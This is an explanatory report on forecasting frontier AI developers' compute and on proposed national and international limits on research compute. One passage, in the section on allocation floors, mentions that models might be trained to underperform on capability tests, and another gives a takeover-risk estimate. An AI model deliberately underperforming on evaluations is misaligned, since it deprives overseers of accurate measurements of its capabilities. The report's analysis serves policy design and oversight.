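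Epoch AI uses 12 GW at the end of 2027 as an example. From 1.9 GW two years earlier, that would be growth of 2.5-fold a year, compared with about threefold a year before. The chips are harder to guess. If OpenAI's compute per megawatt improved by the same proportion as in the previous two years, it would rise from about 917 H100e to about 1,630:

12,000 MW × 1,630 H100e per MW ≈ 20 million H100e

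"Low double-digit" could also mean 10 GW or 14 GW. OpenAI would have 12 million H100e with 10 GW of GB200s, or 23 million with 14 GW of the better chips. Even the highest estimate is below the 28 million from extending past growth, mostly because OpenAI plans to grow its power capacity more slowly than before.

Announcements become more useful closer to the planned date. In May 2026, xAI was aiming to expand its Colossus 2 site to around 1.4 million H100e, and by November Epoch AI estimated that the site had 1.5 million. Schedules for projects further off can change substantially. An earlier Epoch AI analysis reported that Meta's Hyperion cluster, at more than 1.5 GW, would arrive in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028.

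Forecasting from spending plans is a variant of the same method, but it can overestimate compute if prices rise. OpenAI plans to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2025, but the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. If OpenAI paid that much more for all its compute, three times the money would buy only about 2.3 times as much compute. Long-term contracts signed at older prices should protect it from some of the increase.

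### Dividing the total among models

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed the training compute thresholds that governments use. They first project total compute and then divide it among models of different sizes. Their data come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, which has about 450 entries with compute estimates. They fitted their method to the 296 models released from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because its records were probably incomplete.

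Their first step is to project the compute used for all AI work. The database showed total training compute growing 6.3-fold a year, while the AI 2027 forecast implied 3.4-fold, made up of 2.25-fold growth in the stock of compute and 1.5-fold growth in the share of it that AI developers use. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one:

0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

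They then assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.

To divide the training compute among models, they use a pattern that held in every year from 2017 to 2023. Let x be a model's training compute as a fraction of that year's largest run. The share of all training compute that goes to models of size x or smaller is then:

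A(x) = x^k

The exponent k has stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. When it is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90% of the compute. The method also requires the size of the largest run, which Kumar and Manning assume takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. They give more weight to the lower end because they expect more companies to train at the frontier. Their program then draws models at random in each size band until the band's compute is used up. They ran it 1,000 times with different growth rates, exponents and shares for the largest run, which gave the medians and 90% intervals in this table.

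| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year's end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows at an accelerating rate, while the number of new models close to the largest one in training compute hardly changes. Each year, about 7 new models are within a factor of about three of the largest, 15 are within a factor of ten, and 21 to 22 are within a factor of about thirty.

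The steady counts follow from the way the method is built. Suppose the year's training compute is T and the largest run takes a share s of it. Models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 0.9T, and a typical one is about 0.32 times the size of the largest, so their number is roughly:

0.9T ÷ (0.32 × s × T) ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

T cancels out, so more compute makes the models bigger but not more numerous. The number of models in the band depends on the share of compute that the largest run takes. There is room for about five if that share is half, and about 56 if it is 5%. A share of 16%, the middle of Kumar and Manning's range on a logarithmic scale, gives about 18, close to the 15 in their simulation.

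The number of new models above a fixed compute threshold rises each year because the largest model keeps moving further above it. If the largest model's compute grows fourfold a year, it rises by about 0.6 of a tenfold band annually. At about 15 new models per band, each year should bring about nine more new models above the threshold than the year before. Kumar and Manning's median estimates for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP show this pattern, with 22 new models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following years. The total grows by more each year, but its percentage growth falls from 96% in 2025 to 41% in 2028.

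A threshold tied to the largest model would therefore give a regulator a steadier workload, but it would also release a model from the rules once others had overtaken it, even if that model was still just as dangerous.

### Testing the model counts

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023 by comparing its results with the models developers had released. For 2023, the median estimates were 54 models above 10^23 FLOP, 22 above 10^24 and 4 above 10^25, and the actual counts were 54, 19 and 4. The 90% intervals contained the actual count in every year, both for the fixed thresholds and for the counts relative to the largest model.

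This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the years in the test are among those used to fit the method. In four of the twelve comparisons for fixed thresholds, both the real number and the whole predicted interval were zero. Some of the other intervals were very wide, such as 36 to 128 for models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023. 90% intervals should miss about one time in ten, but these never missed in 24 comparisons. The test for 2024 is a little fairer, since that year was left out of the fit. The method predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance.

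The historical counts near the frontier also varied more than the forecast counts. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, while the method's medians were 12, 9, 9 and 9. A regulator should expect its workload to vary a good deal around the average of 15.

The forecast for 2028 is sensitive to some of its assumptions. Giving the two growth rates equal weight raises the median number of models above 10^25 FLOP from 165 to 195. Assigning more of the compute to smaller models, to allow for those missing from the database, raises it to as many as 359. Kumar and Manning also print identical results for two variations, one with more compute for training and one with a milder shift towards small models, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The number of models that a law would cover would also differ from their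 counts. For example, some models will never be sold in Europe, while companies that modify existing models may fall under the rules.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) works in the opposite direction, first projecting the largest run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training length, then drawing the compute of other models from its historical distribution relative to the largest run. Its median of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios give 10 and 80, a much wider range than their 12 to 38, because the scenarios allow investment to stall or boom. Both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Epoch AI also lowered its investment assumptions after finding that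 its projected training runs would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity in 2030.

The latest available count of real models, also from Epoch AI, includes 33 trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that may have been. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum. It is already just inside Kumar and Manning's forecast interval of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025. The list gives estimates above 10^26 FLOP for only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the second is marked as speculative. Adding Grok 4 makes three, the bottom of the forecast interval of 3 to 11, but several leading models on the list have no compute estimate.

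When a developer publishes no training details, Epoch AI often estimates the compute from benchmark scores. On models with known figures, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but if the true figure were 2.2 times lower, the model would fall below the European threshold. As developers disclose less, forecasts of compute use will become harder to check.

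### What bends the trends

OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the total supply of AI compute, so their growth must eventually slow or supply must grow faster. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which two firms together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and doubles after:

ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years

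Epoch AI rounds this to two and a half years. At the same rates, the firms' share would reach 80% after 4.8 years and 100% after 5.6. It can't go higher, so fourfold growth must end by then unless the world total starts growing faster. The limit could come sooner, because the world total grew only 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If it continued at that rate, the two firms' share would double in 1.6 years and reach 80% in 3.2.

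Growth would probably slow well before the two firms held all the compute. Other companies have committed much of the remaining compute under long contracts, and the two firms would have to outbid them for it. After that, growing fourfold a year would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of the United States' gross domestic product. Even at the present growth rate of 70% a year, it would be almost $5 trillion three years later. According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers' capital spending was also on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings or raise outside money to maintain the pace.

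Epoch AI has argued that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A developer can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost at once. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year, and building a $3 billion data centre takes one to two years. A developer spending more than $10 billion may need its own power plant, which takes two or three years to build. Investments of around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four or five years to build.

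Longer lead times slow growth because investors want to see returns before they pay for the next expansion. They are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion at once when they can fund a tenfold one and see whether the resulting products make money. When each expansion takes longer, investors also wait longer for that evidence. When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and the value was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected growing lead times to delay it until around 2035.

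The five-year delay depends heavily on how the lead times add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, so a delay of one year per tenfold increase would add only 1.8 years if counted once. Epoch AI instead lets the delays accumulate from one stage to the next, though it accepts that each tenfold increase might add as little as four months. Developers can also shorten lead times, such as by applying for permits before they have the money. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while a project of that size usually takes one to two years.

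OpenAI has so far shown little sign of the predicted slowdown. Its planned spending on compute in 2026 implies threefold growth, up from 2.2-fold in Epoch AI's analysis. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. These figures suggest that a regulator shouldn't build the slowdown into its forecasts for the next year. They don't refute the argument for a slowdown, because it predicts the largest delays for investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

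Another limit on the compute used in a single training run is how long the run can last. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for about a third of the 4.8-fold yearly growth in their compute. Runs much longer than a year seem unlikely, because better chips and methods would become available in the meantime. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to 4.8 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.4-fold a year, unless developers used more chips at once. Total compute would not grow more slowly, since developers would start the next job on the same chips sooner.

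### GPT-5 and the broken trend

Each new generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if this trend had continued. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier that year. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so extending the trend would have overestimated GPT-5's compute by a factor of at least 15. If GPT-4.5 actually took three times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, the forecast would still have been five times too high.

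Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to advances in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more productive, so a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get the same result.

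OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have required too many experiments and more training data of the right kind than OpenAI had, when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore used a smaller model and scaled up its post-training as far as it could.

OpenAI's total compute use still rose. Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on R&D compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Both figures rely on press reports of OpenAI's projections, and the 2024 figure depends on how quickly the company writes off its chips, but spending rises under both write-off periods that Epoch AI considered. The experiments needed to develop the new methods used compute in addition to the final training run. A regulator that tracked only the size of OpenAI's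 flagship training run would have concluded that the company was cutting back in a year when its capacity more than quadrupled.

Epoch AI expected the break in the trend to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon take up most of the training compute, and further increases would require a larger total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5. The argument is reasonable, but Grok 4, from mid-2025, is still the largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, and public data can't show whether the old trend has resumed.

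### How large an error to expect

None of these sources gives an error range for a developer's total compute one, two and three years ahead. The calculation that follows is not taken from any of them, and it is only as good as its assumptions. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a developer's average yearly growth will lie between 2.5-fold, the rate at which the world's new capacity is growing, and 4.5-fold, OpenAI's rate in 2025. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 3.35, and either end differs from it by a factor of 1.34. After t years the error from the growth rate is 1.34^t. The starting estimate for OpenAI adds an error of about 1.32, and if the two errors are independent, the combined factor E is given by:

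(ln E)² = (ln 1.32)² + (t × ln 1.34)²

For the world total, the same calculation starts from 12 to 16 million H100e in operation and assumes growth between 2.25-fold, as in the AI 2027 forecast, and threefold, as in 2025. Each entry in the table is the factor by which the true total could be above or below the forecast.

| Forecast | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
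| One developer, estimated from outside | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| One developer, with its present total known exactly | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| The world | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

For OpenAI, this means about 6 million H100e at the end of 2026 (range 4 to 9 million) and 20 million at the end of 2027 (range 10 to 38 million). The 2027 range contains the results of all the methods above. The range for the end of 2028, 26 to 166 million, is too wide to be much use for setting a fixed limit.

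Access to a company's records mainly improves the forecast for the first year. By the third year, nearly all of the error comes from the growth rate, and auditing today's chips cannot remove that error. But a regulator that repeats the forecast every year with new records never has to rely on a figure with an error much above 1.3.

Uncertainty grows more slowly in forecasts of model counts than in forecasts of total compute, because the number of models above a compute threshold depends on the logarithm of compute. Kumar and Manning's interval for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP spans a factor of 2.0 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2028, while the range for OpenAI's total compute spans a factor of more than 6 by the third year. Kumar and Manning's intervals don't account for models missing from the database, so the real uncertainty is larger.

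The table also assumes that growth stays within its recent range. A financial crash, a new export ban or even a single contract could push it outside that range. When xAI rented its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic in 2026, it gave up compute equal to 45% of the total it had been using at the end of 2025.

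## How could a government limit one company's research compute?

A government could cap or tax the compute a developer uses for research, or require the developer to use most of its chips for something else. Independent researchers published designs for each approach in the summer of 2026. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower AI development that year, but the limits they favour apply to models and how companies use them, not to total compute.

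### What the companies' leaders have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The request doesn't specify what the tools should restrict, and the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, points out that it could cover many different policies.

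The company leaders became more specific in the autumn. In a 6 September essay quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. Six days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier company to have outside evaluators inside it, and companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He did not ask anyone to stop training models, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

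Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, outlined a possible law. According to Common Dreams (2026), companies would assess risks before training or internally deploying advanced models, independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

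On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The post doesn't mention compute.

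None of these proposals would cap a company's compute. The framework for legislation that Anthropic published in June uses compute only to help decide which companies the law would cover. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to publish risk reports and hire an independent evaluator.

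Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model from November to January. The delay restricts one use of its chips, which can still run experiments or serve customers in the meantime. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one.

### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next

Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Earlier that month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

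The effect of a wait depends on how often better models arrive. Suppose a developer finishes one every 60 days. With a 14-day wait, its researchers could use the newest model for 46 days out of every 60. With a 60-day wait, they would always be one model behind, and with a 90-day wait, one or two behind. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, suggests a nine-month wait, which would put the researchers four or five models behind. If a better model came only once a year, researchers with a 60-day wait would go without the newest one for only two months a year.

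The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because the rule has the most effect when progress is fastest and most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to impose little burden. The public would also tend to get new models before the company's own researchers could use them for AI development. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's proposed waits are too short, and told TechCrunch that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

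During a waiting period, the company can run as many experiments as its chips allow, with the previous model helping. Pachocki attributes OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing capacity, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). If he is right, a waiting period would not have affected the main cause. METR's finding suggests that automation matters more at Anthropic, but even there, "nearly twice as fast" means slightly more than half of the speed would remain without AI's help.

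### Limiting how well a model predicts text

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to build models beyond a common limit until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman endorsed the proposal. Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should take effect.

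A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let pᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that did come next at position i. Over N tokens, the loss L and the perplexity are:

L = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^L

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely tokens. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as in the formula, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5. Pachocki thinks, based on extrapolation, that new capabilities he can't yet name may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He is not proposing that range as the limit.

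Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. But Exame notes that the companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different data, and that work done after pre-training can make a model more capable without changing its pre-training perplexity. Much of the progress since late 2024 came from better post-training, so a limit on pre-training perplexity would have missed it. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measurements.

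The limit would also let a developer use any amount of compute on experiments to find better methods, as long as it didn't build a model that exceeded the limit.

### Reserving compute for customers and safety research

The allocation floors that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 would require a frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making its models more capable, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents for its researchers.

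OpenAI had an estimated 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The floors would have assigned about 1.22 million of these to customers and 435,000 to safety research, leaving 87,000 for capabilities. That is less than a tenth of the roughly 900,000 the company was using for all R&D. The cut would therefore be severe at first, though the 5% left for capabilities would grow with the company's total compute.

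A developer could evade the customer floor by disguising research as customer service. It might pay another company to generate training data with the developer's models and hand over the data. It might also train on its records of customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on any data retained from serving customers. Independent or government auditors would have about the same access as a privileged employee and would check that the compute assigned to customers was actually serving them. If penalties were harsh enough, staff interviews and whistleblower protections might replace the audits.

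That level of access may be hard to get. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators "employee-like" access, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they are withholding some of it to protect their intellectual property.

For the safety floor, auditors would mainly check that the company publishes its results and code. Most research will probably improve safety and capabilities at once, and the company will know far more about it than any regulator. If it has to publish, the company gains little by using this compute for capability research, because it pays for all of the research while its competitors share the benefit. But the company won't want to use its best production code in experiments it must publish, so the safety research could be done on models unlike those it deploys. The AI Futures Project would exempt some code, such as code that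 reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exemptions. It would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough to do no harm if companies used all of it for capability research, and raise it to 25% once the rules worked.

The simplest version sets the customer floor at 100% and amounts to a pause. Any chip not serving customers would have to stand idle, so the company could not train a new frontier model. It could still generate training data before the rule took effect, and its engineers could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose this pause with almost no preparation, and treats it as a stopgap until the other rules are ready.

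The group's model assumes that the 70% and 25% floors begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, and that the published safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, which brings the effective capability share to 10%. The group finds that keeping the percentages constant adds most of the extra time at relatively low capability levels. It would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AIs can help with safety research. It therefore wants the government to measure the capabilities of internal models and adjust the floors accordingly. Companies might train their models to underperform on these tests, though the group thinks auditors could detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks.

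The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work in a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below a threshold such as 1% a month. The group's example has three frontier companies and a 40% total risk of AI takeover, down from 75% at full speed. If each company ran an independent risk of 1% a month for 18 months, the time that the most dangerous stretch of progress would take at full speed, the total would be:

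1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%

This is close to the group's 40%, but a slowdown would lengthen that period. After 30 months, the same monthly threshold would allow a total risk of about 60%, so the threshold would have to become stricter as the slowdown went on.

Risk estimates also depend on judgement, so a government could use them to punish a company it dislikes. In November, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project made a similar criticism of Amodei's proposals. They argued that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so a company could continue dangerous work with official approval.

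### Capping and taxing research compute

Felipe Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, published in June 2026, would limit R&D compute directly. He isn't sure that a slowdown will ever be desirable, and offers the design in case it becomes so. It has four parts:

- a yearly cap on each company's total R&D compute
- a tax on R&D compute below the cap, at a rate that rises with the amount used and starts high enough to exempt small companies
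- a separate cap on the compute used in any single training run
- a larger R&D allowance for a company with an approved safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress

Calero targets all R&D compute because final training runs use only about 10% of it, though he warns that this figure comes mainly from one estimate for one company in one year. Most algorithmic improvements come from the other 90%. The cap on single runs stops a company from putting its whole allowance into one enormous model. It also works sooner, because a limit on research takes time to affect what companies can build. A huge training run is also harder to disguise as serving customers than thousands of small experiments are.

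Some invented numbers show how the parts fit together. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's 900,000 H100e for R&D would do about 1.1 × 10^28 operations in a year. Suppose the cap is 10^28 FLOP and the tax starts at 2 × 10^27. The tax on each additional operation rises evenly from nothing at that point to 100% of the operation's cost at the cap. If C is the company's R&D compute, C₀ the level where the tax starts, C₁ the cap and p the cost of one operation, then between C₀ and C₁ the company owes:

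tax = p × (C − C₀)² ÷ (2 × (C₁ − C₀))

At $1.95 per H100e-hour, 10^27 operations cost about $1.4 billion. A company that used 6 × 10^27 operations would owe about $1.4 billion in tax, and one at the annual cap would owe about $5.5 billion. The second company would have twice as much taxable compute and pay four times as much tax. If a single run were capped at 10^27 operations, a company could train ten models of that size a year, but only if it ran no experiments.

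The allowance for safety cases gives companies a commercial reason to invest in safety. But to approve a safety case, reviewers would have to decide what makes a model safe enough. Experts disagree about that, which is partly why Calero prefers a general slowdown to detailed safety rules. If the reviewers couldn't agree, the ordinary cap would still apply. Companies would also have a strong incentive to write persuasive documents, and Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify risk reports in a way that would stop a determined company from gaming them.

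### Caps, taxes or tradable permits

A cap fixes how much research compute a company may use but leaves the cost to the company uncertain, while a tax fixes the price but leaves the amount uncertain. Calero chooses between them according to how the harm grows. He would rely on a hard cap for loss of control and catastrophic misuse, where one more step in capability could cause a catastrophe and the government therefore needs to control the amount. For harms that rise gradually, such as social disruption, he prefers a tax, because companies can still pay for their most valuable work and will drop the rest.

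Calero acknowledges that the companies willing to pay most for compute might also be the ones doing the most dangerous research. A company that expects AI to speed up its own research would be among the last to be deterred by price. A fixed tax also weakens as companies grow richer. If a tax doubled the price of OpenAI's research compute, the planned threefold growth in its compute spending would offset the increase in less than eight months. Calero sees some benefit in this gradual loosening, since it releases pressure that would build up under a fixed cap. But to maintain the same restraint, the government would have to keep raising the rate.

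A government could issue a limited number of permits for research compute and let companies trade them at a market price, as governments do for carbon emissions. Tradable permits suit carbon because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. Calero doubts that they suit AI, because an operation used for frontier research is more dangerous than one used at a start-up. If ten companies each had permits for 10^27 FLOP of research and the leading company bought the other nine companies' permits, the total would still be 10^28 FLOP, but all of it would be at the company closest to dangerous capabilities.

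This is a good argument against unrestricted trading, but company caps don't limit the total. More companies could enter, each with its own allowance, or one company could split itself up to claim several. Calero also notes that company caps restrain only the leaders, which lets others catch up, and that companies learn from each other's published research, so a limit on the whole field might be necessary too. A government could limit both the total and each company's share by issuing a fixed number of permits and capping how many any one company may hold.

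Calero also proposes a tax on running the most capable models if they start to cause mass unemployment. The tax would work against the AI Futures Project's customer floor, which pushes companies to run their models for as many outside customers as they can.

### Which compute counts as research?

All of these rules require someone to sort a company's computation into categories. The table applies three of the rules to cases that are hard to classify. For the waiting period, it uses Anthropic's version, which exempts alignment, security and other safety work. Some entries are inferences from the general rule, because the proposals don't discuss every case.

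| Use of compute | Allocation floors | R&D compute cap | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating training data in-house | Uses up the 5% | Counts | Older models only |
| Training on customers' conversations | Banned | Counts, probably including the original conversations | Unclear |
| Coding agents for AI researchers | Uses up the 5% | Counts | Older models only |
| Agents for the finance department | Uses up the 5% | Probably doesn't count | Allowed |
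| Research for both safety and capabilities | Fits the 25% if published | Counts | Allowed if the company classes it as safety work |

Under Calero's principle, compute counts as R&D if the company controls it and the output benefits its research in any way. Money spent on access to other companies' models counts too. The rule covers synthetic data, the text or solved problems that one model generates to train another, but read literally it can also reclassify compute after the year's accounts have closed. If a developer serves a customer in November and trains on the conversation the following March, the November computation becomes research. The AI Futures Project's outright ban is stricter but easier to apply. It also has gaps. A contractor could use the developer's agents to discover a better training method and sell the idea to the company, and an idea isn't obviously "data".

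Internal use is easier to classify under the floors, because an auditor only has to check whether the user is an outside customer. But the finance department then has to compete with researchers for the same 5%. Under Calero's cap, the auditor has to know what each agent was working on, and a coding agent might repair the billing system and the training software on the same day. Researchers' use of coding agents is growing fast, so classification mistakes could soon matter a great deal.

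Research that serves both safety and capabilities is a problem for all three proposals. Calero's cap counts both kinds of research, so nobody has to separate them, but safety research competes with everything else for the same allowance. A company at its cap might cut safety research first, unless the work was likely to win it a larger allowance. Anthropic's waiting period requires separating the two, and Tech Trenches complains that the company decides for itself which is which. The AI Futures Project's floors depend on how much published safety research helps capabilities. The group assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety helps capabilities as much as spending 5% on them directly. If safety compute helped capabilities half as much as the same amount of direct spending, the effective capability share would be 17.5% instead of 10%.

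### Acting only above a risk threshold

The Institute for Progress would have the government wait for stronger evidence of danger before imposing any restriction. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff away from that research. The company could use them instead to serve customers, build new applications, make AI safer or make society more resilient. These uses are much the same as those covered by the AI Futures Project's floors, but the institute sets no percentages.

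Its case for waiting is that the benefits of AI progress are large and the danger of automated research is still uncertain. Fully automating the research might only keep progress at its present rate. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration, while Anthropic's own showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend. METR's later finding about Anthropic strengthens the case that AI help already matters, but doesn't show how dangerous it is. A threshold might also allow a compromise, since people who don't expect AI research to accelerate could accept a rule they think will never apply. Even so, Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a summary of the institute's report, that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

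The institute does want the government to prepare now, partly because a frightened public might otherwise demand a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres. Its recommendations include legal protection for whistleblowers, better technology for verifying how companies use their chips, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates AI models.

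A threshold is only useful if the government can act soon after a company crosses it. The institute reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every seven months. At that rate, it would more than triple during a year of argument over whether a company had crossed the threshold. The AI Futures Project also objects to waiting until software engineering is fully automated, because AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that this had happened. Its members disagree about whether aggressive limits would be good today, but all favour starting with moderate ones so that the government and the companies can learn how to run them. They would prefer to try a safety floor of 5% to 20% first.

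Calero suggests automatic triggers to avoid the delay. A limit would take effect when an agreed measure passed a set value. The measure could be, for example, the share of a company's compute that goes to running AI for its own research, or the growth rate of benchmark scores. Another option is to publish a schedule of limits in advance, based on a forecast of progress. The schedule would apply unless officials overrode it.

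## How would limits across countries work?

A limit in one country leaves companies elsewhere free to catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of several proposals for a worldwide limit. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next country would probably need a couple of years. Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt the agreement.

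### Runs, clusters and chips

An international limit can apply to the size of a training run, the speed of a cluster (a group of connected chips), or the number of chips that countries make or hold. Nuclear treaties have limited both single events and totals. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep every underground test below 150 kilotons but did not cap the number of tests. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers.

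Suppose a treaty allows runs of up to R operations, clusters of up to S operations per second, and N chips. Each chip has a rated speed r and a utilisation rate u, and a year has Y seconds. Then:

- one run ≤ R
- one cluster's work in a year ≤ S × Y
- all chips' work in a year ≤ N × r × u × Y

A limit on the size of each run doesn't limit the total. If R is 10^24 FLOP, a million H100s could complete 12,000 runs a year just below it, and more chips could complete more. If the treaty also limits clusters to 10^19 FLOP/s, each cluster can do at most 3.15 × 10^26 operations a year, or 315 of these runs, but a country can still build more clusters. The treaty limits the world's total only if it also limits the number of clusters or chips.

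A limit on chips is enough to cap total compute, because chips can't run faster than their rated speed. But a government could still use all of its chips for one very large training run. A treaty meant to prevent the most capable models therefore needs to limit the size of each training run, even if it also limits chips.

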